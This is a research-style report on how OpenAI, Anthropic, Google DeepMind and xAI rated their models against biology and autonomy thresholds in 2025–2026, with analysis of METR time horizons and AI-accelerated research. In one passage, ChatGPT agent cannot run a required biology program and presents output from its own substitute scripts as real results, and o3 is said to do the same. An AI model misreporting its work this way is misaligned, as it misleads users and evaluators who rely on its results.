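OpenAI first warned that its models were approaching High in the same month, in the system card for deep research. This ChatGPT feature, powered by an early version of o3, searches the web for many minutes and writes a report. OpenAI wrote that several biology tests indicated its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known threats, and that it expected them to cross that threshold soon.

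In April OpenAI revised the framework and dropped the Low and Medium levels, so the ratings no longer showed changes below the High threshold. It released o3 and o4-mini a day after the date on the new version and reported only that neither had reached High.

OpenAI repeated the warning more formally on 18 June in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), saying it expected upcoming models to reach High, while o3 and other current models remained below it. It had already put early versions of its planned protections on those current models, and had used what it learned to improve its filters and human review. An OpenAI executive told Axios that the protections would need something like "near perfection" (*OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, 2025). Like Anthropic, OpenAI was building safeguards before it had a model that clearly required them.

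OpenAI also described running its dangerous-capability tests early and regularly during the training of frontier models. A series of scores from these tests could show whether a model's biological ability rose mostly during pretraining or afterwards, but OpenAI's system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 do not include one.

### The case for treating ChatGPT agent as High

ChatGPT agent combined deep research with Operator, an earlier product that controls a web browser by looking at the screen. It added a terminal for running code and connections to services such as Google Drive. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) places the underlying model in the same family as o3.

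OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent met its definition of High, but it treated the launch as High. It had seen an incremental improvement over earlier models that were already close to the threshold, and it reasoned that improvements that look minor individually can together take a model past it.

The automated tests fit that description, since none showed a large jump:

| Test | Result for ChatGPT agent | Expert scores for comparison |
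|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions with images | No higher than earlier models | 40% average, which even GPT-4o beat |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols, 108 open questions | Highest score so far | 42% median, above every model |
| Unpublished questions on practical know-how | Above the 63% mark, below the 80% mark | 63% for the 80th-percentile expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers |

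The virology test gave OpenAI very little information by then, because GPT-4o, which OpenAI had rated Low a year earlier, already scored above the human average on it. On the protocol test, the agent's best-ever score was still lower than that of a typical scientist with a doctorate, which gave little support to the argument that the agent was dangerous. OpenAI also asked experts from the contractor Signature Science to test for the Critical level. They found that the model could pull together published literature but gave no significant help with designing new threats.

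A trial with novices found little effect either. Contractors with technical backgrounds outside biology took one quiz with a search engine and another with ChatGPT agent. They averaged 44.7% with the search engine and 50.5% with the agent on one subject, and 37.8% and 36.9% on the other. But they used the agent with its safeguards on, so the result is better evidence about the safeguards than about what the model could do without them.

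### How small steps add up

A hypothetical example shows the problem OpenAI described. Suppose each model's score on a test has a standard error of 3 points. The difference between two models' scores then has a standard error of about 4.2 points (3 times the square root of 2). If each new model is 4 points better than the last, each gain is smaller than that error and looks like noise. After five releases the total gain is 20 points, nearly five times the error, but a company that compared each model only with its predecessor could clear all five without noticing it.

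OpenAI's definition of High guards against this, because it measures the gain from the tools of 2021 and not from the previous model.

The argument's weakness is that it does not identify which step crosses the threshold. In February, OpenAI believed its models were on the cusp of crossing it, so it could have used the same reasoning to treat o3 as High in April. It did not, and in June it still placed o3 below the threshold. The readiness of safeguards may have affected the timing, as it may have at Anthropic, though OpenAI has not said so.

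If OpenAI was right about the small steps, no single release was decisive. ChatGPT agent came last and received the High designation, but with a slightly different release schedule, another product would have received it. The July launch therefore does not prove that tools produced the capability.

One stage of development could still have been decisive, because several small releases can all owe their gains to the same kind of work. Between o1 and ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's reasoning models improved through some mixture of more reinforcement learning, better base models and more tools. If the base model barely changed over that period, reinforcement learning and tools would account for nearly all of the gain, even though no individual step was large. If OpenAI moved to a better base model, pretraining would account for some of the gain. The company has not disclosed enough to settle this, and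 its account of the July decision is equally consistent with both possibilities.

### The expert sessions

OpenAI invited seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each testing a helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent on potentially dangerous biological tasks. Some tasks only required an answer, such as explaining or troubleshooting a procedure, while others were agentic, such as operating specialist software or downloading data. The experts then filled in a survey about how well the agent had performed, whom it would help, and how it compared with other models and resources they knew.

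They rated the agent's average success on the tasks they attempted at about 7.7 on a scale from 1 to 10. OpenAI reported that the agent performed on average like a subject-matter expert on the question-and-answer tasks. It did worse on the agentic tasks, where it sometimes gave incomplete responses or ran into technical faults.

This is some evidence against the view that tools were the crucial addition. The agent's new feature was its ability to act, yet the experts rated it higher on work that mostly needed knowledge and reasoning, which the o3 family already had. However, the sessions cannot show how much better the agent was than o3, because they had no control group and OpenAI did not publish scores for an older model on the same tasks.

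The experts saw substantial potential for the agent to help people misuse biology. They expected the largest gains for graduate students and for researchers from neighbouring fields who already had laboratory experience and judgement, rather than for novices. Such people might get through days of reading in minutes. Someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of biology would still need practical skill and a sense of when the model was wrong. Some of its errors could set even a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars. The experts worried most about a resourceful, persistent novice.

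OpenAI defines High by help to novices, so this finding supports the designation less directly than a reader might assume from the 7.7. It fits better with a second route to harm, in which a model directly helps people who are already skilled. Outside experts had identified this route while helping OpenAI plan its safeguards, and OpenAI added protections against it before launch, although it was not part of the official threshold.

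### Was the agent any more capable than o3?

Much of the published evidence suggests that ChatGPT agent is o3 with more tools. OpenAI found minimal differences between the two on cybersecurity tests and no improvement on tests of AI research. The agent also did no better than o3 on the virology questions.

SecureBio agreed in part, after eight members of its AI group tested a helpful-only version of the agent. It judged the agent to be roughly at o3's level, except on tasks that depended on finding and combining several sources, where the agent was better. On ten very hard questions that required a thorough literature search, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio thought the agent's advantage on such tasks gave it some qualitatively new abilities that would be useful to a malicious user.

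Two SecureBio virologists then spent about ten hours questioning the agent by hand. They found that it cited sources more accurately than earlier models had, which made obscure publications easier to reach. It could also complete a multi-part request covering background, experimental design and practical advice in one go, while earlier models had needed more steering.

The two readings are compatible. The underlying model apparently knew little more biology than o3, but it could find more information, and a person using it had less work to do. SecureBio's finding matters more for judging whether the product makes a novice more dangerous, because novices use products and not bare models. The near-tie with o3 is more relevant to which stage of development gave the model its knowledge.

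SecureBio's evidence is also a limited measure of what was new in July. SecureBio ran the questions by hand through the chat interface and had picked the ten hard ones because o3 usually failed them. During testing the agent began giving quick answers instead of doing long searches, apparently because of a change to the product, and its scores on two other sets of questions fell below o3's. The agent got its research skills from deep research, which OpenAI had released in February and rated Medium. Some of the abilities that looked new compared with o3 may therefore have been available to ChatGPT users for five months.

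In one SecureBio test, the agent could not install or run the specialist biology program that the task required. Instead, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as results from the real program. SecureBio had seen o3 do the same. A skilled user might catch this, but the novices whom the High threshold concerns probably would not.

### GPT-5 and the model that OpenAI left out

GPT-5, released on 7 August, is a group of models behind one interface. A router sends most questions to a fast model, gpt-5-main, and harder ones to gpt-5-thinking, which OpenAI trained with reasoning reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3.

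OpenAI also treated gpt-5-thinking as High without definitive evidence, though its reasons were weaker than for ChatGPT agent. It described the model as still on the cusp of the capability and applied the High safeguards mainly to prepare for future updates that might make the model more capable.

Outside testing supports the modest description. SecureBio found gpt-5-thinking broadly similar to o3 in biology, with 41.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test against o3's 42.0%. On a new set of troubleshooting questions drawn from unpublished lab protocols, it scored one percentage point higher than o3. OpenAI had placed o3 below High in June, but seven weeks later it treated gpt-5-thinking as High despite the nearly identical biology scores. The date of the designation is therefore a poor guide to when the capability appeared.

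OpenAI assigned no biological level to gpt-5-main and did not mention the model in its commentary on the biological tests. It described its new system of real-time monitors as covering all traffic to gpt-5-thinking and the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini, and it singled out only the reasoning models for the High safeguards. gpt-5-main may still have had some protection, because OpenAI had reported in June that it ran biological monitors on every product with a frontier model.

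OpenAI released gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking on the same day but gave the High designation only to gpt-5-thinking, the one with reasoning training. This is some evidence, though not very strong, that reasoning training was needed to get near the threshold. However, OpenAI has not said whether the two share a base model, and gpt-5-thinking may have had a larger one. Companies also tend to concentrate testing on the model they expect to be most capable, so gpt-5-main may lack the designation more because OpenAI was less concerned about it than because tests showed it fell short.

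OpenAI also considered the compute a model uses when it runs. The gpt-5-thinking-pro version runs several lines of reasoning in parallel, which can raise scores. OpenAI tested it separately on biology because gpt-5-thinking was so close to the High threshold, and applied the High designation to both versions.

### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind's policy sets an early-warning line below each critical capability level so that the company can prepare before a model reaches that level. Its June 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 Pro found that the model produced detailed technical knowledge about biological and other weapons of mass destruction, but that no Gemini model consistently got users through the hardest stages. On 1 August, Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, an enhanced reasoning mode that explores several ideas in parallel. In the model card, it reported that Deep Think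 had reached the early-warning line for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but did not conclude that it had reached the critical level. Since Deep Think builds on the Gemini 2.5 generation, additional reasoning training and compute at the time of use are more likely than a larger pretraining run to explain the change. Google's biological assessments were largely qualitative, so outsiders cannot tell how big the change was.

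xAI, the developer of the Grok models, took a different approach. In its risk management framework of August 2025, it set its main biological criterion by behaviour, accepting a system for release if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions. Grok 4 therefore never received a designation comparable to High, even though its abilities were similar. SecureBio's comparison in the GPT-5 card gives Grok 4 45.8% on the text-only virology questions, against 44.8% for o3 and 46.0% for gpt-5-thinking. Whether a model of that ability crossed a threshold in mid-2025 depended on who had made it. A count of threshold crossings across companies would mix differences between models with differences between policies.

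### OpenAI's models in 2026

High has since become OpenAI's normal biological rating for new models. OpenAI treated all three versions of GPT-5.6 as High: the flagship Sol, the cheaper Terra, and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. As with Anthropic's smaller models, whatever brought the flagship models near the threshold in 2025 was no longer limited to them a year later.

OpenAI also rated GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, as High. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it still called this precautionary and said laboratory trials might yet change the conclusion. It based the rating partly on four tests, and Astra exceeded the indicative threshold on three. Because Astra refused many questions, OpenAI also calculated an upper bound that counts every refusal as a correct answer.

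| Test | Score | Counting refusals as correct | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Practical know-how | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Whether Astra crosses the threshold on the practical know-how test depends on how its refusals are counted. The test has 60 questions, so the scores correspond to about 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. If Astra had done as well on the refused questions as on the 44 it answered, it would have scored about 86%, above the threshold. But the refused questions may have been harder.

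Astra's score on published protocols is more surprising. OpenAI originally reported 43% for o3 with browsing in April 2025, but later lowered this figure after removing more leaked answers. Nearly a year and a half after the original report, Astra, a far more capable model, still scored in the low-to-middle 40s, below the expert mark. OpenAI thinks two of the other three tests may have become too easy to be useful. Together, these tests can support a precautionary High rating, but they are not good enough to show when a model crossed the threshold.

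The Critical level covers models that can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or complete the whole process without human intervention. OpenAI replaced most of its tests for this level in 2026, and Astra scored below the preliminary threshold on all four current tests.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026 and rated both High in biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). SecureBio tested Astra before release, including a version without biological safeguards. It found that some scores were higher and others lower than those of earlier models, with no distinct step change in biological ability (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026).

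## Autonomy thresholds and the evidence from software tasks

At the end of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI could still rule out the main dangers from autonomous AI work, unlike those in biology, though Anthropic's margin had become thin. Software tests also offer some of the best public evidence on what sped up AI progress, because their answers are easy to check and METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, has measured many companies' models on one scale.

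### What each line demands

Anthropic set stricter requirements at each of three levels of model autonomy. By the time a model could do a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software tasks alone (the checkpoint), the company aimed to have ASL-3 security fully or nearly in place. If a model could replace an entry-level remote researcher (AI R&D-4), Anthropic also had to make a reasoned case that identified the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explained how it had reduced them. If a model could dramatically accelerate AI progress (AI R&D-5), Anthropic required at least ASL-4 security, which is meant to stop state-backed thieves.

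OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework had a category called model autonomy, which covered a model's ability to improve itself, copy itself and acquire resources. The April 2025 version replaced it with AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if it helps OpenAI as much as a capable mid-career engineer assisting each researcher would have in 2024. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can fully automate AI research, or if it speeds up progress to about five times the 2024 rate for several months.

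Neither company defines its main autonomy threshold by a coding score. Fixing bugs is a small part of a junior researcher's job, so a model can do very well on software tests and still be below the threshold.

### What Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 could do

Anthropic used two tests of whether a model could do two-to-eight-hour software tasks. The first used 42 problems that would take an engineer more than an hour, drawn from SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real bug reports from Python projects. To pass, the model had to solve more than half of them on average over ten runs. The second was a METR task in which the model writes an efficient program to remove near-duplicate lines from a large file. A trial succeeded if the program scored at least 80% on a standard accuracy measure, and the model had to succeed in 20% of trials.

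For AI R&D-4, Anthropic built two suites of harder tasks. In the first, a model has to improve machine-learning code, train small models or write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language. The second uses scaled-down versions of projects that Anthropic's researchers have worked on.

| Test | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 | Anthropic's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard software problems solved, out of 42 | 15.4 | 16.6 | more than 21 |
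| Deduplication trials that succeeded | 8 of 29 | 15 of 46 | 20% |
| Speeding up core numerical code, best run | 42× | 73× | 4× to 100×, by variant |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model, average | 1.9× | 3.0× | 4× |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot, best run | 0.35 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Building a scaffold for a weaker model, best score | 0.675 | 0.625 | 0.9 |
| Compiler, basic tests passed | 50% | 64% | 90% |
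| Second research suite | 0.365 | 0.355 | 0.6 |

Opus 4 therefore passed only one of the two checkpoint tests. Its deduplication result is unlikely to be luck, because a model with a true success rate of 20% would succeed at least 15 times in 46 only about 3% of the time. Sonnet 4's 8 successes in 29 are much less convincing, since such a model would do at least that well about 21% of the time. Anthropic decided the test was saturated, meaning models now did too well on it for the results to rule anything out.

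The most striking gain was in speeding up numerical code, where Claude Opus 4 reached 73× in its best run, compared with about 16× for Claude Sonnet 3.7. But Opus 4 stayed below the threshold on the hardest variant. The robot result also came from a single run, and most of the other runs were well below the threshold.

Both new models did worse on the second research suite than Sonnet 3.7, which scored 0.440. Anthropic was still looking for the causes but noted that it had mainly optimised the prompts and settings for the older model. If that explains the drop, the new models' poorer fit with the scaffold lowered their scores on those tasks by more than the new generation of training raised them.

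Four of Anthropic's technical staff each spent more than two hours trying Opus 4 on their own research. None thought it could do the whole job of a junior researcher. Four people are too few to estimate how much the model speeds up research, but a model that could replace a junior colleague would probably have convinced at least one of them.

Opus 4 was only slightly ahead of Sonnet 4 on the hard software problems, and it trailed on the scaffold task, the second suite and the compiler's advanced tests. But in the biological planning trial, most of the gain since Sonnet 3.7 appeared only in Opus 4. Its larger size seems to have mattered less for software than for helping novices plan, which would make sense if both models got most of their software skill from reinforcement learning on coding tasks.

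### OpenAI's ratings

OpenAI rated o1 Low on model autonomy in December 2024. In January 2025, o3-mini, a small and cheap reasoning model, became the first OpenAI model to reach Medium, because it was better at coding and research engineering. A month later OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 Low, although it was the company's largest pretrained model at the time.

The autonomy ratings distinguish the development stages better than the biology ratings, which were Medium for both o1 and GPT-4.5. The small model o3-mini, which had reasoning training, received a higher autonomy rating than GPT-4.5, a far bigger model without it. The result is modest, because Medium was a low threshold and o3-mini still did poorly on tests closer to real machine-learning research, where a High rating would have required it to do well.

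ChatGPT agent, which added tools in July 2025, showed no improvement on the software and research tests that OpenAI uses to assess self-improvement. It scored about the same as o3 at reproducing ten published research papers from scratch, with or without browsing. All of OpenAI's models since o1 had done about equally well on 97 multiple-choice questions from its job interviews, and scores on its 18 interview coding questions had already saturated.

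### Which lines models had reached by the end of 2025

Anthropic concluded that neither Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, nor Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, had reached the AI R&D-4 threshold. The decision was harder for Opus 4.5 because its benchmark scores had roughly reached the cutoff that Anthropic had set for ruling the threshold out. The company therefore relied on a survey of 18 heavy users of its coding tool, none of whom believed that the model could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job.

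| Line | Position at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medium on model autonomy | o3-mini reached it in January |
| Anthropic, two-to-eight-hour checkpoint | Opus 4 passed one of two tests in May; METR's estimates for later models fell inside the range |
| Anthropic, AI R&D-4 | Not reached, but Opus 4.5 was roughly at the rule-out marks |
| Anthropic, AI R&D-5 | Not reached |
| OpenAI, High on AI self-improvement | Not reached |

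The checkpoint mattered much less in practice by then, since Anthropic already had ASL-3 security for its strongest models. The company's growing reliance on surveys was a bigger weakness. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR thought the staff survey gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such surveys badly. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before it could automate all of it.

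### How METR measures time horizons

A time horizon measures how hard a task a model can do, with human working time as the unit. METR hires skilled engineers and machine-learning and security specialists, times them on each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. It runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

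ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · ln(t)

Each model has its own constants a and b. The left side is zero when p is 50%, so the 50% horizon is the time at which b · ln(t) equals a. Models usually finish tasks much faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours.

The 50% figure also averages over tasks with very different success rates. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

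*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure in March 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of around 50 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that this growth might have sped up in 2024. In a January update, METR (2026) expanded the set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated many of the horizons.

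| Models included | Doubling time, 2025 task set | Doubling time, 2026 task set |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with old estimates for the earliest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Horizons grow a little under fourfold a year if they double every 196 days, and about 17-fold if they double every 89 days. The new tasks steepened the curve by lowering the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 57% and 35% and raising the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty than the old ones. It had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

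### Is part of the speed-up an artefact?

The time a task takes humans may be a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fitted a more flexible curve to METR's 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Above and below that range, it rises roughly as METR assumes. A jump in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

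Frontier models passed through the flat stretch at about the time the trend sped up. On the 2026 tasks, GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of around 5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, which implies a doubling about every 80 days. The horizon then doubled about every 113 days to reach 320 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. These are crude comparisons between single models with wide error ranges, but they suggest that the speed-up was real and that the flat stretch exaggerated it, since a doubling time of 113 days is still much shorter than 196 days.

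The faster pace also held up under other checks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added the uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less robust, since counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. Horizons also describe clean, self-contained tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark extrapolations with OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

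The speed of growth is better established than the size of the tasks that models can do in a real job. Growth in Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks also sped up in 2024, so a quirk of METR's tasks probably doesn't fully explain the speedup.

### A catch-up in reinforcement learning

Many people attribute the faster pace to reasoning reinforcement learning, which began as a tiny part of the cost of training a model. A stage that starts this small can grow very fast for a while. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute on pretraining and 1 on reinforcement learning. Increasing the reinforcement learning tenfold would raise total compute by only about 9%.

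| Reinforcement learning | Total compute | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | |
| 10 | 110 | 9% |
| 100 | 200 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 450% |

The first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds very little to the project's total compute, and the second adds a manageable amount. The third multiplies the total by 5.5, so from then on reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the developer's total supply of chips. If this catch-up caused the speed-up, progress should slow towards its earlier pace once reinforcement learning takes a large share of the compute.

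The timing only loosely fits the explanation that reinforcement learning sped up the trend. Two straight lines fitted to the logarithms of METR's time horizons meet in about spring 2024, months before OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September. Several models on the faster line also do not write out long chains of steps. The explanation could still be right if developers were already using reinforcement learning on coding tasks, as some observers suspected when Claude 3.5 Sonnet proved unusually good at software that June. The companies have not published enough about their training to show whether they were, and the date when the trend sped up is also uncertain.

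Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, and that is where models have improved most. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes poor results on two tasks that depend on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Larger pretraining should help with judgement as well as coding, so this gap suggests that the extra coding skill came from later training.

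The predicted return to the old pace had not happened by November 2026. This counts against a pure catch-up, but not decisively, because AI systems were by then helping to build their successors, and that help could have masked a slowdown.

### More compute spent on each answer

Horizons could also have risen because developers allowed more spending on each task. The philosopher Toby Ord argued that if costs grow faster than horizons, part of the trend comes from rising spending and cannot continue for long, because a human would eventually be cheaper.

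But longer tasks use more compute, just as they take more of a person's time. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* therefore compares the cost of using a model for a task with the cost of hiring a person to do it. Suppose a person charges $100 an hour and a model does a one-hour task for $3. If its successor does a four-hour task for $12, it still costs 3% of the human price and has just become able to do longer tasks. If the successor needs $100, its cost has risen to 25% of the human price, and part of the gain comes from increased spending that no one can repeat many times.

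Redwood Research thought that progress in 2025 was mostly of the first kind, but it illustrated the argument with invented data. The claim can be tested with real data from METR's published runs, using token counts and list prices to estimate costs. Near each model's 50% horizon, successful attempts cost about 3% of what a person would, and this percentage did not rise from one frontier model to the next. If successes that cost more than one thirty-second of the human price are not counted, the horizon has still doubled about every three months since 2024.

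Ord found rising hourly costs because he calculated them differently, dividing the budget a model needs to reach its full horizon by the length of that horizon. The budget has to cover the longest and most expensive tasks the model solves, which are much longer than the horizon, so the result is too high. GPT-5 needed a budget of more than $10 a task to reach a horizon of one to two hours, but the median cost of its successes on tasks of that length was $1.29.

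Spending per task is thus a poor explanation for the growth in software horizons, though it may matter more elsewhere. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, roughly half of the measured progress is associated with higher spending per answer. Much of the benefit of extra compute at the time of use also depends on reinforcement learning, because a model without reasoning training gains little from writing for longer.

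### Larger models

Model size grew throughout the period and probably raised horizons throughout. It can explain steady growth in horizons well, but it doesn't explain a change of pace well unless models began to grow faster in 2024, and public evidence does not show that they did.

METR's 2025 measurements also suggest that model size played a modest role. On the original tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a time horizon of 56 minutes, Sonnet 4 had 75 and Opus 4 had 86. Measured in doublings, the smaller Sonnet 4 achieved about two thirds of the gain from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4, compared with 17% of the gain in the biological planning trial. Sonnet 4.5, from the cheaper line, reached 122 minutes in September, slightly above the 114 minutes of Opus 4.1, released the month before.

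The error ranges are wide enough to reverse any of these rankings. Opus 4's runs from 44 to 144 minutes and Sonnet 4's from 38 to 132. Some evidence also suggests that model size matters. Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes only two months after Sonnet 4.5 reached 122, which could mean that bigger models gain more from the same later training when tasks are long. Claude Mythos Preview, which outsiders believe belongs to a larger class than Opus, showed another jump in the public data in 2026.

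Reinforcement learning fits the software record of 2024 and 2025 better than the other two explanations. It was the part of training that changed, the gains appeared where it is easiest to apply, and most of them went to smaller models. The case for it over larger pretraining is clearer for the change of pace than for the total gain, because a reasoning model still depends on what it learned in pretraining.

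### Acceleration in 2026

Time horizons soon became too long for METR's tasks to measure reliably. Cotra had forecast in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By early March, METR already estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. The range was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the set had too few tasks that the model could not do. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours on that set was unreliable.

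METR then built harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year, and that public models reached up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. January's doubling time of 89 days was shorter, but it came from different tasks, so the difference does not by itself show a slowdown.

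By then METR had also spent 11 weeks interviewing about 15 Anthropic employees and examining the company's internal figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning and compute. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. Its estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models.

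AI assistance can speed up work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and scaffolds, so it is not a separate stage of development. METR's evidence might have shown how the gains were divided among the three. However, METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold information that could help competitors.

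The speed-up mattered for Anthropic's policy, which by then had a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. It was less sure in the private version, and METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from an indicator there. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a post quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), writing that the line for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed.

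EconoTimes reported that OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra a High rating for AI self-improvement when it released the model on 17 November. A week earlier, Anthropic had written in an amended securities filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this finding on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Under Anthropic's policy, the threshold applies whether the speed-up is observed or expected, so the filing does not identify a released model that met it.

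## Reasoning models compared with ordinary models on biology tests

Reinforcement learning seems to have helped most in software, where a program can check whether an answer works. No program can quickly check advice about a failed biology experiment, so any gain in biology from reasoning training has to carry over from other subjects or come from biology questions with a fixed answer. Comparing reasoning models with ordinary models, released around the same time without that training, gives a rough test. On OpenAI's virology questions, the reasoning model o1 scored 18 points higher than GPT-4o, while GPT-4.5, an ordinary model with a much larger pretraining run, scored 15 points higher.

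### Conditions for a fair comparison

Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one isolates the effect of reasoning training only if the two differ in little else. They should share a base model, so that both learned the same biology in pretraining. They should also have the same tools and test format, and testers should treat their refusals the same way.

Refusals can affect scores more than all other differences between models. OpenAI (2025) gave GPT-4.5 long written questions about five stages of creating a biological threat. Before safety training, the model scored 25%, 28%, 59%, 0% and 19% on the five stages. Afterwards it scored 0% on all of them because it refused to answer. Leaving refused questions out of the score helps only if the remaining ones are typical. When SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, only two models beat it on a test about dangerous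 human pathogens, and one of them, Claude Opus 4, had refused more than 90% of the questions.

Helpful-only versions are not a reliable substitute either. SecureBio ran the same pathogen test in 2025, and OpenAI published the results with GPT-5. The released o3 scored 58.3% and a helpful-only version scored 46.0%, although refusals were rare. For gpt-5-thinking, the scores were 53.7% and 42.9%. Two versions of presumably the same base model can therefore differ by more than ten points in biology, a larger difference than many of the gaps between reasoning and ordinary models.

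Few released pairs meet all these conditions, partly because companies seldom disclose which base model a product uses. OpenAI has not said which base model o1 was built on, though many outsiders assume it was GPT-4o.

### OpenAI's models on five biology tests

GPT-4o is a useful baseline because OpenAI took two different approaches after it. OpenAI added reasoning training with o1 and scaled up pretraining with GPT-4.5, which it called its "largest and most knowledgeable model yet". It then used fine-tuning and human feedback on GPT-4.5 much as it had for GPT-4o. The scores below come from the GPT-4.5 system card and OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*. A dash means OpenAI did not give a numerical score.

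| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3-mini | Deep research (early o3) | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, one right answer, 350 questions | 41% | 56% | 59% | 53% | similar to GPT-4.5 | 40% average |
| Errors in published protocols, written answers, 108 questions | – | 18% | 24% | 18% to 23% | 28% | 42% median |
| BioLP-Bench, protocol troubleshooting, short answers, 800 questions | – | 29% | above 29% | about 38% | above 29% | 38.4% |
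| Practical know-how, multiple choice | – | 72% | 63% to 68% | up to 68% | 72% | 63% for the 80th percentile |
| Hazardous knowledge, multiple choice, 1,520 questions | – | 83% to 85% | 86% | 86% | 90% with browsing | 60% |

The models scored about the same on multiple-choice tests of knowledge. On hazardous knowledge, GPT-4.5, o1 and o3-mini all scored between 83% and 86%, far above the expert baseline. On practical know-how, GPT-4.5 tied with deep research, and as of August 2025 gpt-5-thinking had not beaten o3. Neither kind of training seems to have affected these scores much, though the hazardous-knowledge test may have been too easy by then to show a difference.

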